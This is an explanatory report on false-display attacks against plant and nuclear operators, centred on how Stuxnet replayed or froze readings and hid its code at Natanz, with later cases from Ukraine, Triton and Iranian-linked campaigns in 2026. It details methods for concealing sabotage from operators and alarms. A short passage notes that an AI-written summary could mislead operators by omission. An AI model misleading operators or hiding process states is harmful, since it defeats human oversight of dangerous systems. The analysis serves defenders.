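# Stuxnet and false operator displays as a precedent for deceiving nuclear operators

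## What is a false-display attack, and how do operators see the systems they run?

Stuxnet is malware that came to light in 2010. Its makers built it to damage the gas centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and to keep the staff from seeing why the machines were failing. Operators monitored the centrifuges on control room screens. One screen showed the gas pressure at each stage and a dot for each centrifuge, green if it was running and grey if the plant's protection system had isolated it. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) reconstructed how the earliest known version of the malware would have affected that display. It would have closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, which would have raised the pressure. The screen would have continued to show ordinary pressures, because the malware would have recorded 21 seconds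 of genuine readings and replayed them in a loop. Langner worked from the code and footage of the plant, and he had no information on how many of the plant's machines carried the malware. His reconstruction therefore describes what the attackers designed, and it is harder to establish what the staff actually saw.

A false-display attack makes an operator's screen differ from the real state of the system, so that the operator acts wrongly or does nothing. Stuxnet is the standard example. Reactor staff and the military crews who watch for missile attack also depend on screens, and some of those crews may come to read text written by an AI model instead of the measurements. Whether the same deception could work on either group depends first on how measurements reach their screens.

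### From the sensor to the screen

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the general layout of operational technology, the computers that monitor or run physical equipment. The basic unit is a control loop. A sensor measures something, such as temperature or pressure, and sends the value to a controller, a small industrial computer that engineers often call a PLC. The controller compares the value with a target and commands a valve, motor or pump in response. The loop then repeats, with each cycle lasting from milliseconds to minutes.

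The control loop can run without a human. Operators monitor it through a display that shows the state of the process and lets them change the targets. In a large installation, a central server usually sits between the controllers and the displays. It collects values at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are 5 seconds and 60 seconds), stores them, and raises an alarm when one leaves its permitted range.

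The pressure reading at Natanz is a good example because Langner traced most of its route to the screen. The plant piped its centrifuges together in groups of 164, each with 15 stages, and each stage had a pressure sensor. The sensor's electrical signal went to a small device called a pressure controller, which converted it to millibars using a calibration, a stored correction that matches signals to pressures. The number then went, probably through a gateway, to a larger controller that managed up to six of these groups and stored the number in its memory. Monitoring software read the number from that memory and displayed it in a box on the screen.

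So a pressure reading goes through one physical conversion and at least three computers before an operator sees it. The screen shows only what the last of those computers received from the one before it, not a direct measurement of the gas.

Langner points out that the monitoring software gets its values from the controller's memory and never communicates with the machinery directly. The memory stays current only while the controller's normal program keeps refreshing it. If something suspends that program, the old values stay in memory. For a quantity that ought to hold steady, such as the speed of a centrifuge rotor, a frozen value looks exactly like a normal reading.

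Alarms don't help much against a false display, since software alarms usually work from the same stored values as the screen. A spare server doesn't help much either if it collects its data from the same controller. NIST observes that designers build considerable redundancy into these systems to survive faults, but warns that it may not be enough against a malicious attack. A backup protects against a broken part, but not against a false value that both the original and the backup receive.

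### Stolen, missing and false data

Security specialists classify attacks by what the victim loses. Attacks on confidentiality expose data to people who shouldn't have it, attacks on availability keep data or services from people who need them, and attacks on integrity change the data. Someone who copies an enrichment plant's pressure records learns something valuable, but the control room screens still show the correct readings. Operators of physical equipment therefore tend to rank integrity and availability above confidentiality, as NIST notes, and safety above all three.

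False-display attacks are attacks on integrity, and people often confuse them with loss of view, in which the operator can no longer see the process and knows it. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) is an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. Its recent examples include a 2026 attack on US water utilities in which intruders changed the passwords on controllers exposed to the internet, leaving the utilities unable to monitor equipment such as water towers and pumping stations. Loss of view is serious, but the victim can start responding to it, usually by sending somebody to look at the equipment and run it by hand. A separate entry, MITRE's *Denial of View*, covers the temporary form, in which the view returns once the interference ends.

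A false display gives operators no reason to check the equipment itself, because the incorrect data arrive on time and in the right format. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), which cites Stuxnet as an example, describes cases where the process may be in a very different state from the one on the screen, for a short or long time.

These definitions can overlap. If a connection fails and the screen keeps showing the last value it received without marking it as old, the operator has technically lost the view but is in practice looking at a false display, even though no one forged anything. The difference is whether the operator knows the view is lost, which depends as much on the screen's design as on the attacker.

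Deceiving an operator also takes much more effort than blinding one, which can require as little as changing a password. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1565 Data Manipulation*, an attacker would probably need special expertise and a long period of gathering information to falsify a complex system convincingly. This fits Langner's guess that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He was an outsider but knew the code well.

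### Concealment and fabrication

A false display can conceal a problem by showing normal conditions, or fabricate a danger that does not exist. NIST's list of possible incidents includes both, with attackers sending operators inaccurate information either to disguise changes they have made or to provoke a harmful response. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) draws a similar distinction for forged status reports.

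Concealment mainly leads operators to do nothing. They don't close a valve or call maintenance because nothing seems wrong. It can also make sensible actions harmful. An operator who sees a low pressure reading may reasonably let in more gas, which could be disastrous if the real pressure isn't low. Stuxnet's looped readings were a replay attack, a type of concealment in which the attacker records genuine readings and later presents them as current. This method appeals to attackers because every value came from the plant, including the small random fluctuations.

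Fabrication can prompt operators to take unnecessary action, such as an emergency shutdown of a healthy plant. It can also help conceal a real problem. MITRE describes attackers who invent errors in one place to draw attention away from the real trouble in another.

Whether concealing a real danger or fabricating a false one is worse depends on what the operator can safely do when in doubt. Many industrial processes have a safe state, and an operator who isn't sure can stop the machines and lose some production, so concealment is the greater worry in a plant. People who watch for a nuclear attack have no equivalent safe state. A fabricated attack could lead them towards war when nobody has attacked, and a concealed one could make their side lose its chance to respond.

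### Where a reading can go wrong

Following the route of a measurement gives a list of the places where someone could falsify it.

1. The sensor or its calibration. An attacker can interfere with the instrument, or leave it alone and alter the stored correction, so that a true signal becomes a false number. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet did this to the pressure sensors at Natanz, so that any pressure at all came out as normal.
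2. The controller. It can receive correct values and pass on different ones, or stop refreshing the values it holds.
3. The network. Someone placed between the controller and the control room can change messages on the way or forge new ones. MITRE names nine kinds of equipment that forged reports can target, including operator displays and the controllers of safety systems.
4. The display software, along with the server and database behind it. True data arrive and the screen shows something else.
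5. The summary. Often an operator doesn't read the measurements, and relies on a digest that a colleague or a program has made from them. An AI summary is a text or an assessment that a model produces from many inputs and that the operator reads in their place. It can mislead by leaving something out, even when every reading underneath is correct.

The position on this list matters because everything downstream of the falsification receives false data. If the calibration is false, the automatic protection acts on the same wrong values the operator sees, which at Natanz would have kept the relief valves shut while the pressure rose. If only the display software is false, the controllers still have the true values and the automatic protection can still work. The true values remain upstream of the falsification, in the raw data (the sensor measurements before any filtering, combining or summarising),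 and a check is only useful if it draws on a source the attacker hasn't reached. One of the detection methods in MITRE's entry compares what a device reports with an independent second measurement of the same thing. When a summary is falsified, the raw data may be sound and stored on a nearby server, but this helps little if the reader has no access to them or no time to check them.

### The people who watch for missiles

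Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that link warning of an attack, and a country's leaders, to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes an estimate that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Early warning matters most here. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff and how ground radars then track it in mid-flight. Crews at the satellite control stations and radar sites handle these data first, then report to a Missile Warning Center and to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses whether North America is under attack. NIST would call this a monitoring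 system, because the sensors send their values to a station where a human analyses them and have no direct connection to any machinery that acts.

The crews pass on a description of an event. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examined a partly redacted US military instruction from 2011 that may since have been superseded. Under it, crews pick out a possible launch from background noise such as solar glare, work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and notify the command centres by data link or by voice. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". One protection is dual phenomenology, which means using two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. All of this has to happen quickly. A missile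 from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Analysts think a President who wanted to retaliate before the attack damaged US forces or the command system would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide.

"Nuclear operators" therefore covers enrichment plant staff, reactor staff and warning crews. The kind of evidence differs for each group. For enrichment staff, it comes from a real attack. Outsiders have reconstructed the attack in detail from its code, but much less is known about what the people in the control room believed at the time. For reactor staff, the case rests more on similarity. NIST counts nuclear reactors among the sectors that use operational technology, so the general route from sensor to screen applies to them too,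 but a reactor has different physics and different protection systems from a hall of centrifuges. For warning crews, the public evidence comes from false alarms. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, has records of the morning of 9 November 1979, when warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. There were no missiles. Because no attacker caused the false display, the episode is rather poor evidence of how hard it would be to plant one, though it is good evidence of how crews respond.

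## What did Stuxnet do to the readings at Natanz, and were the operators fooled?

Stuxnet contained two attacks on the centrifuges, and they falsified the readings in different ways. The earlier attack raised the gas pressure while replaying recorded readings. The later one changed the speed of the rotors and hid this mainly by stopping the program that updated the readings. The operators probably didn't know for a long time why their centrifuges were failing, but the public evidence doesn't show how far false displays were responsible for this.

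### The overpressure attack

The centrifuges at Natanz, an old design called the IR-1, broke often, so Iran's engineers had built a protection system that let production continue around the broken ones. Three fast valves on each centrifuge could cut it off from its neighbours when it started to vibrate. Shutting off several centrifuges in the same stage raised the gas pressure in the rest, so the engineers gave each stage an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a set limit and let gas escape into a dump system. Langner thinks Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this arrangement. But anyone who controlled the valves could raise the pressure and then keep it from falling.

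The earliest known version of Stuxnet did this. Somebody uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the American security company Symantec, describes step by step how it worked and agrees with Langner on the main points. This version targeted the Siemens S7-417, the controller that ran the valves and pressure sensors for up to six of the plant's cascades (groups of 164 centrifuges).

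The malware placed itself between the controller's electrical connections and the plant's own program, so every signal in either direction went through it. Most of the time it passed the signals on unchanged. Before attacking, it waited about 30 days for the plant to settle. Most pressures had to be within their expected range, the valves had to stay still for 300 readings in a row, and at least one cascade had to have been running for more than 35 days (or all of them for more than 297 days in total). Waiting for steady conditions presumably improved the recording, because any disturbance in it would have repeated each time the recording played.

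The malware then took 21 snapshots of the incoming signals, one second apart, and fed them to the plant's program over and over. The program kept running and passed the recorded values to the monitoring software. If it tried to move a valve, the malware blocked the command.

Meanwhile the malware closed valves to cut off every centrifuge in the first two and last two of the 15 stages, and between half and five-sixths of those in most of the others. It left stage 10 fully open because the gas entered there. In total, it shut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade, and gas kept flowing into the rest with no way out. This could go on for about two hours, long enough for the 21-second loop to play more than 300 times.

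The attack had to fit one plant very closely. McDonald and colleagues found that the malware searched the controller's configuration for labels in Natanz's format, including the names of its centrifuge halls and the number of machines in each stage. According to Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, the United States and Israel built Stuxnet together after earlier software had spent months mapping the plant's computers. The Americans then tested the weapon on replica centrifuges, borrowing some that Libya had given up. Sanger's *New York Times* report relies on unnamed American, European and Israeli officials, and the code alone doesn't identify its makers. The close fit was also a weakness. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner thinks this alone would have made the overpressure attack useless.

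### Why the alarms would have stayed silent

The looped recording explains the screens, along with any alarm that worked from the same numbers.

But the exhaust valves didn't depend on the main controller's program. Each stage had its own small pressure controller, which signalled the valve to open when the measured pressure exceeded the limit. These controllers would still have released the gas if the malware had only fed old data to the main program. The false calibration that Langner suspects would have kept them from reacting. The malware would also have had to miscalibrate the sensors on the pipes that carried gas in and out of the cascade. With the outlets blocked, those sensors would otherwise have shown dangerously high pressure on one side and dangerously low pressure on the other, which would have shut the main feed valves and set off an alarm.

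McDonald and colleagues don't mention calibration. In their account, the malware took some extra pressure readings to use in the replay, and if it couldn't get a good reading of the normal pressure, it used default values its makers had written into it. Some of the false pressures may therefore never have come from the plant, so the term "replay" is not quite accurate.

The accounts also differ on how the attack ended. Langner says the exhaust valves stayed closed throughout. McDonald and colleagues say the malware opened nearly all the auxiliary valves, a group that includes the valves serving whole stages, for roughly the last ten minutes. It did this when pressure near the feed point exceeded five times the expected value, or otherwise when a time limit was reached. This is hard to reconcile with Langner's theory. If the malware had made every pressure sensor read normal, it would have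 had trouble detecting a fivefold rise unless it left some sensors alone or could still read the uncorrected signal. Langner suspects that it relied mostly on vibration sensors to determine when to stop, which would partly resolve the conflict.

If the malware falsified only what passed through the main controller, an engineer could have seen the real pressure by reading it directly from one of the small controllers. If Langner is right, even that reading would have looked normal.

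The analysts also disagree about what the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues expect that five times the normal pressure would cause serious damage and could even turn the uranium gas solid. Langner thinks the attackers meant to stop well short of that, because the sudden loss of hundreds of centrifuges would have led Iranian engineers to the cause fairly easily. On this view, the aim was to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during the attack. A rotor might have failed days later, when the screens were showing true readings again and held no sign of the attack. It is unknown whether any of this happened at Natanz. McDonald and colleagues take the attackers' later change of method as a hint that the first method hadn't fully met its goals.

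### The rotor-speed attack

On 22 June 2009, Stuxnet's makers compiled the first known version that used the new method, twelve days before the old version was due to stop spreading. The new method targeted the centrifuges' motors instead of their valves. Each motor drew its current from a frequency converter, a power supply that sets a motor's speed. A smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, set the frequency that the converters produced. One hertz corresponds to 60 revolutions per minute (rpm).

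Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) sets out the timetable. The malware first monitored the converters for about 13 days to confirm they were running in the expected range. It then set the frequency to 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 rpm, for fifteen minutes, compared with a normal speed of about 63,000 rpm. About 27 days later, it set the frequency to 2 hertz, or 120 rpm, and then back to normal, which took fifty minutes in all. The cycle then repeated. The speeds would have been wrong for little more than an hour in every eight weeks.

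The rotors may not have reached the speeds Stuxnet commanded. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that 1,410 hertz is close to the speed at which an IR-1 rotor flies apart, but thought the fast phase might end before the rotors reached that frequency. They also thought the slow phase might slow the rotors by less than 200 hertz, because a heavy rotor takes so long to run down, which would have left the centrifuges turning at more than 50,000 rpm. Langner, by contrast, describes them as coming almost to a stop.

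To hide the attack, the malware suspended the plant's own program while it sent its commands, which left the speeds from just before the attack frozen in the controller's memory. This was cruder than the looped recording, but probably enough to fool operators who expected the speeds to stay constant.

It isn't clear that anyone at Natanz was monitoring rotor speed. The malware was designed for an S7-315 connected to WinCC, a Siemens monitoring program, but Langner couldn't find a WinCC screen in any footage of the control rooms. There may have been panels in the centrifuge hall instead. If nobody monitored rotor speed, the attack didn't need a false display.

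Albright and colleagues report that the malware also switched off the converters' own warnings, which would have alerted operators to a change of speed. Symantec found that it suspended a routine that might have begun a safe shutdown in an emergency, if the plant had set it up in the usual way. The malware deceived engineers too. When someone used an infected computer to inspect a controller's program, it removed its own code from what came back, so the program looked clean.

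The attack left the protection system alone. When a rotor cracked, the valves would still have isolated the centrifuge, and the control room screen would have shown one more grey dot. The operators' screens therefore correctly showed that centrifuges were failing, but the attack hid the reason. Langner compares the engineers' position to "chasing a demon in the machine".

### The 21 seconds belong to the pressure attack

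The 21 seconds of normal readings that Stuxnet replayed came from the S7-417 controller, which handled valves and pressures, and were part of the overpressure attack. Many accounts wrongly place the replay in the separate attack on rotor speeds. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of research on faults and attacks in computer-controlled machinery, still makes this mistake and says that the recording was of rotation speeds. Langner calls the mix-up the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and adds that the same method wouldn't have worked on the smaller controller used in the rotor-speed attack.

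The two attacks are easy to confuse because the version that analysts first studied, in 2010, contained both, with the speed attack active and the overpressure code unused. Langner at first assumed that they ran at the same time. Analysts also disagreed about whether the unused code could run at all. Symantec thought it was unfinished, because a block of data it needed was missing. Langner (2011) found that implausible and suggested that the missing data might have been part of the plant's own program, but he wouldn't claim that the code had ever run at Natanz, writing "we just don't know". The 2007 sample cleared up much of this. Its overpressure code was complete, and by 2013 Langner too described the copy in the later version as dormant.

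Langner's correction doesn't address a different playback that Symantec's dossier describes in the speed attack. According to the dossier, the malware recorded the converters' normal frequencies and played them back to WinCC during the sabotage, using a Siemens software library that it had replaced on the Windows computer. Langner's flat statement that the speed attack replayed nothing seems to concern the controller, so he and Symantec could both be right about different machines. The comparison of versions by McDonald and colleagues gives Symantec's account a little support, since the later malware intercepted several functions for reading data that the 2007 version did not. Nobody seems to have settled the matter in public.

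An operator would have seen the old speed on the screen either way. According to both analyses, the plant's program was suspended, so even an uninfected computer would have read out-of-date speeds from the controller. The true speed was available only from the frequency converters or the centrifuges themselves.

The distinction matters more to people who design defences. Bulusu treats Stuxnet as the standard example of a replay attack, and a method that looks for repeated patterns in the data might catch a looped pressure recording. That method would not help if the screen showed one constant number for a value that was supposed to stay constant.

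### How many centrifuges did it break?

Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Their estimate drew on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects the plant. The trouble was concentrated in A26, one of the plant's three modules. In June 2009, 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and by the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, which held 1,804 centrifuges. *How Digital Detectives Deciphered Stuxnet, the Most Menacing Malware in History* (Zetter, 2011) also describes technicians hauling centrifuges out of the halls at the time of an inspection in January 2010.

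The IR-1 often failed even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA told ISIS that normal losses could reach ten percent a year. With the 8,692 centrifuges Iran had installed at the peak, that would be about 870 a year, or a little over 200 in three months. Losing 1,000 in a few months is well above this, although the comparison is rough because many of the installed machines weren't running. The gap isn't large enough to rule out an ordinary cause, such as a batch of badly made parts. Albright and colleagues considered that possibility but thought it didn't explain why the machines in A26 ran for so long before failing, or why the module built before it had done relatively well.

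The best evidence for Stuxnet is that the speeds in its code match the IR-1 centrifuge. The malware returned the rotors to 1,064 hertz. In 2008, before the speed attack existed, a government official had told ISIS that this was the IR-1's nominal speed. The top speed in the code is close to the rotor's breaking point. The timing fits too, since the new version began to spread in June 2009 and A26 started to decline that summer. However, ISIS couldn't confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of frequency converter that the malware looked for. If it didn't, the speed attack would never have started. Output of enriched uranium also rose between November 2009 and February 2010, although it stayed well below what the centrifuges should have been able to produce.

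The Iranians may have replaced some of the 1,000 centrifuges because they suspected sabotage, rather than because the malware had broken them. Officials told Sanger that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down a whole group of 164 to look for sabotage, and that they removed machines that had seemed to be working well.

Sanger also gives a different date, saying that nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running went down in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the outside world had learned of Stuxnet. ISIS's date seems more reliable because it rests on inspectors' reports, while Sanger's depends on the memories of officials who can't be questioned. The IAEA's report for November 2010 also showed about 1,000 more centrifuges receiving gas than before. That is hard to reconcile with a large loss that summer, though not impossible, since Sanger calls the loss temporary.

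Langner is more cautious than either, noting that every problem in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had another cause. Even so, it seems more likely than not that Stuxnet contributed to the losses in A26, though how much is unknown. Its effect on Iran's programme as a whole is also disputed. Langner estimates a delay of two years, and Sanger reports internal US estimates of 18 months to two years, which some experts doubted. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock as spares.

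### What did the staff believe?

Most of the public evidence about the control room comes from Sanger. The officials said that centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, that the malware sent the control room signals indicating normal operation, and that intercepted communications showed the Iranians were mystified. One planner said they had expected Iran to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Another participant said the aim was to make the staff feel stupid, and that it worked. Some of the staff lost their jobs. In an interview excerpted by Harvard's Belfer Center, Sanger said that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew their centrifuges were failing but didn't really know they were under attack.

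This is plausible, but the sources had helped to run the operation and had reason to present it as a success; Langner remarks on how eager they were to take credit. The details also don't quite match the code. The only version known from 2008 attacked valves, not rotor speeds, so the officials either described it loosely or had in mind one of the versions that analysts have never recovered. More importantly, the operators could have been mystified by broken centrifuges without believing a false screen. Iran had struggled with the IR-1 from the beginning and would have had plenty of innocent explanations for the failures, whatever the screens showed.

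Sanger claims that the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. If true, this is the best sign that false readings had some effect on the staff, because a problem with spare parts would not explain it. But Sanger attributes the story to talk within the IAEA, which makes it third-hand at best, and dates it only as "later". No Iranian source or inspection report has publicly confirmed it.

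If it did happen, the staff had found a sensible remedy, since a person standing next to a centrifuge doesn't depend on the controller's memory. The false readings would also have stopped hiding the attack, because the operators no longer trusted their screens. But the operators would then have had reason to doubt correct readings as well as false ones, and to use staff and time to check both.

*Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers* (Hagerott, 2014) argues that the operators should have caught the attack sooner. The deception covered only what came through the computers. Rotors speeding up from 63,000 rpm to 84,600 would have whined, and a hall of centrifuges slowing almost to a stop would have gone quiet. Hagerott, a former chief engineer of a US Navy nuclear plant, thinks the silence would have been even more obvious than the noise, and blames the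 staff for relying on their instruments when they could have learned more by listening. Hagerott also reads Stuxnet as an attack mainly on people. Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges, so destroying machines could achieve only so much, while confusing the engineers and wearing down their confidence could slow the programme for longer.

Hagerott is right that sound was an independent channel the attackers could not falsify, but goes too far in judging the staff at Natanz. Hagerott takes the facts from Langner, who says only that experienced staff might have noticed the change if they had taken off their protective headsets in the hall. The judgement also depends on how far the rotors slowed. If Albright and colleagues are right that the speed may have dropped by less than 200 hertz, the hall never went silent. The pitch would have changed for less than an hour, and then not again for weeks.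 Someone also had to be in the hall at the time and recognise the change as a fault. In Hagerott's favour, where the malware controlled several cascades through the same WinCC system, it attacked them all at once, which would have made the change much easier to hear.

Stuxnet also left subtler clues. Langner's team found that an infected WinCC computer requested data from the controllers every five seconds, and that no legitimate program used this data. The traffic was obvious in a laboratory with the right equipment. To find it at Natanz, somebody would have had to suspect the control system, and staff had little reason to do so in a plant full of unreliable centrifuges.

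### How the malware came to light

As far as the public record shows, nobody found Stuxnet by noticing a wrong reading. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, had been looking into computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. On 17 June 2010 it reported Windows malware that spread through a previously unknown flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files. In August Symantec reported that the malware could hide code on industrial controllers, and in November Langner published the discovery that it fed them recorded data.

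The attackers made later versions of Stuxnet far more conspicuous. The 2007 version spread only through project files for Siemens controllers, and to an antivirus researcher it looked like a legitimate or perhaps pirated engineering project. The later versions could copy themselves across networks and from USB sticks, using stolen digital certificates and several previously unknown Windows flaws. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant and needed the malware to reach it by spreading on its own. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran.

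Sanger's officials instead said that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop that had been connected to the centrifuges' controllers. Langner rejects this because an infected controller held only the part of the malware that attacked the machinery, which could not infect a laptop. Stuxnet more likely spread through contractors who worked at Natanz and also had other clients. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, which fits this explanation.

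Iranian officials gave a different account. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said Iran had found the virus through its own vigilance and stopped it from doing any harm. Within a week President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Neither said when Iran had discovered the virus. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that in 2010 the team had done no testing of its own and was following the foreign analyses. The overpressure code had been in a public collection of malware samples since 2007, but Langner doubts anyone would ever have recognised it if the later version hadn't been so easy to spot.

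## Have later attackers hidden their work from operators in the same way?

Most later attackers have not. In the best-known intrusions into control systems since 2010, no public account describes attackers playing recorded readings back to a control room, as Stuxnet was built to do with pressure readings at Natanz. Several of these attackers cut off the operators' view or let them see exactly what was happening. The closest parallel emerged in 2026, when US agencies reported that Iranian-affiliated hackers had falsified operators' displays and disabled alarms at American organisations, including water and energy systems. The hackers' methods were cruder than Stuxnet's, and the agencies have published too little to show how well the deception worked.

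### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity distribution company in western Ukraine watched on one of their screens as intruders, who had taken over the workstation from outside, moved the cursor to the controls for a substation's circuit breakers. The intruders opened the breakers, which cut off the customers on those lines. Zetter reported in *Wired* that an operator tried to regain control of the mouse and couldn't, and that the intruders then logged the operator out and changed the password. They attacked two other distribution companies the same afternoon. About 225,000 customers lost power, most for a few hours.

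Meanwhile, the screens accurately showed the breakers opening. The attackers focused instead on slowing the recovery. They wiped workstations and wrecked the devices that carried commands to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close breakers by hand.

The attackers also flooded a company's telephone lines with calls, which kept customers from reporting that their power was out. Customers' calls are an independent channel because they share no sensor or network with the control room's display. These attackers did not use a false display, but anyone using one to hide a blackout would also have had to block the phones.

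A year later, on 17 December 2016, malware opened the breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. The Slovak security company ESET, which named the malware Industroyer, found that it could command breakers directly, without anyone moving a mouse, and could also wipe computers. At first the attack looked like a more automated version of the one in 2015.

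In 2019 Dragos, an American industrial security company, argued that the attackers had planned something worse. The malware included a tool for freezing protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. Operators who had lost their screens would hurry to restore power by hand, perhaps without knowing that the protection was gone. The tool failed, apparently because its makers got the format of the network addresses wrong.

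If Dragos is right, the attackers meant the loss of view to hide something else. Operators whose screens go dead can easily assume that the screens are the only problem. As with Stuxnet's pressure attack, though, the evidence for the plan comes from the code, and nobody knows what the staff would have noticed.

### Triton, 2017

In August 2017, safety controllers shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate computers that stop the process if it becomes dangerous. According to press accounts, the engineers on duty had seen nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, and the process was in fact running normally. Intruders had been trying to install malware, which investigators called Triton, on the safety controllers. The processors inside each controller check one another's work and are designed to trigger a shutdown when they disagree, which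 is what happened.

So the displays showed the process correctly, but the operators wrongly assumed that the safety controllers would respond to a real emergency as designed. Correct temperature and pressure readings would not have corrected that assumption.

The Triton intruders hid their work mainly from engineers. The malware posed as a genuine program for reviewing the safety system's logs, and if it failed to take over a controller, it could overwrite its own code there with meaningless data. Stuxnet similarly hid its code from engineers who used an infected computer to view a controller's program. Investigators never recovered a final payload for Triton, so it is unknown whether the attackers meant to cause an accident or would also have falsified the operators' screens.

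The plant had already had a similar shutdown in June. The manufacturer examined the equipment then and found no sign of an attack, and the plant resumed operating. The intrusion was discovered only because the intruders tripped the safety system again in August. If they had been more careful, the June shutdown would probably still be recorded as an equipment fault.

### The defaced screens of 2023

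CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, wanted its victims to know they had been attacked. In late 2023 it attacked small controllers with built-in screens, made by the Israeli company Unitronics. According to iTnews' *US water facilities under attack, cyber agency warns*, the group first claimed on Telegram in October to have hit victims in Israel, and had begun attacking targets in several US states by 22 November. Most of the attacks replaced the screen's display with an anti-Israel message. One American municipality began running some of its water facilities by hand.

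The FBI's joint advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports at least 75 compromised devices.

Defacement is close to the opposite of a false-display attack, because an operator who sees a political slogan in place of the water level knows at once not to trust the device. But the slogans may have drawn attention away from a less visible change to the controllers' programs. The FBI and its partners add that the group replaced the controllers' valid ladder logic (a common graphical language for programming controllers) with its own, and that this malicious code "continues to be observed to date". A utility that restored the display and changed the password could have left the altered program running. The agencies don't report that this happened at any utility, but they were evidently still finding the code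 in the summer of 2026.

### The campaign of 2026

That same advisory, numbered AA26-097A, deals mainly with a newer campaign. The FBI and five other US agencies published the first version on 7 April 2026. They reported that Iranian-affiliated hackers had reached controllers exposed to the internet and disrupted organisations in the water, energy and government sectors, including local municipalities. The hackers tampered with project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and manipulated the data on operators' displays. The confirmed effects were still fairly limited, consisting of stolen project files and false data on screens. The agencies had confirmed attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation.

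In an update on 22 July, the FBI and its partner agencies reported that the hackers had also targeted Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers, and had modified and deleted parts of the controllers' programs. The agencies write that these changes "disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic", so a system could enter an unsafe condition without alerting its operators.

During its pressure attack, Stuxnet left the plant's own program running and gave it false inputs, so its logic produced the wrong results. The hackers of 2026 instead changed the program itself. An alarm is usually a simple comparison inside a program that warns operators if, for example, a level passes its limit. Without that comparison, the screen can show the true level well past the limit and no alarm will go off. Even if every number is correct, the display as a whole is false, because operators with dozens of values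 in front of them take the absence of an alarm to mean that every value is in range.

At one victim, the agencies say, the hackers loaded a project file that kept the program's existing instructions for the equipment downstream but added others that overrode those responsible for safe operating limits. The equipment presumably kept working as usual, so the staff would have had little reason to examine the controller. Some of the changes in the wider campaign were in reusable modules, blocks of code that a program can call from many places, so an engineer who read only the main program might have seen nothing new.

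In the advisory, the agencies don't say which displayed values the hackers falsified, whether the screens looked normal or alarming, how long this lasted, or whether any operator acted on it. "Manipulation" could mean a tank level held at a normal-looking figure for days, or absurd numbers that somebody spotted within a minute. The agencies think the group wanted to cause disruption, so it may have intended some of the false data to be noticed.

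The disabled alarms suggest concealment but don't prove it, because deleting part of a program also deletes any alarms it contained. The selective changes at the one victim are better evidence, because keeping the useful part of the program while overriding the safe limits looks like an attempt to avoid being noticed.

The agencies learned of the disruption by working with the victims, and they date it from March 2026 at the latest. A few organisations had suffered operational disruption and financial loss, so some of them probably noticed the effects before they knew the cause. The hackers had probably been active for some time by then. Of the eight network addresses that the FBI published in April, seven had belonged to the group since January 2025. The hackers may only have been looking for exposed controllers in 2025, so this doesn't show that any operator's screen displayed false information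 that year. But the agencies did ask organisations to search their records for past as well as current activity.

### From screens to safety controls

On 30 November 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team at the American company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, an investigation done with Siemens. It describes a group that moved from highly visible defacement to manipulating safety controls. The group targeted water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain.

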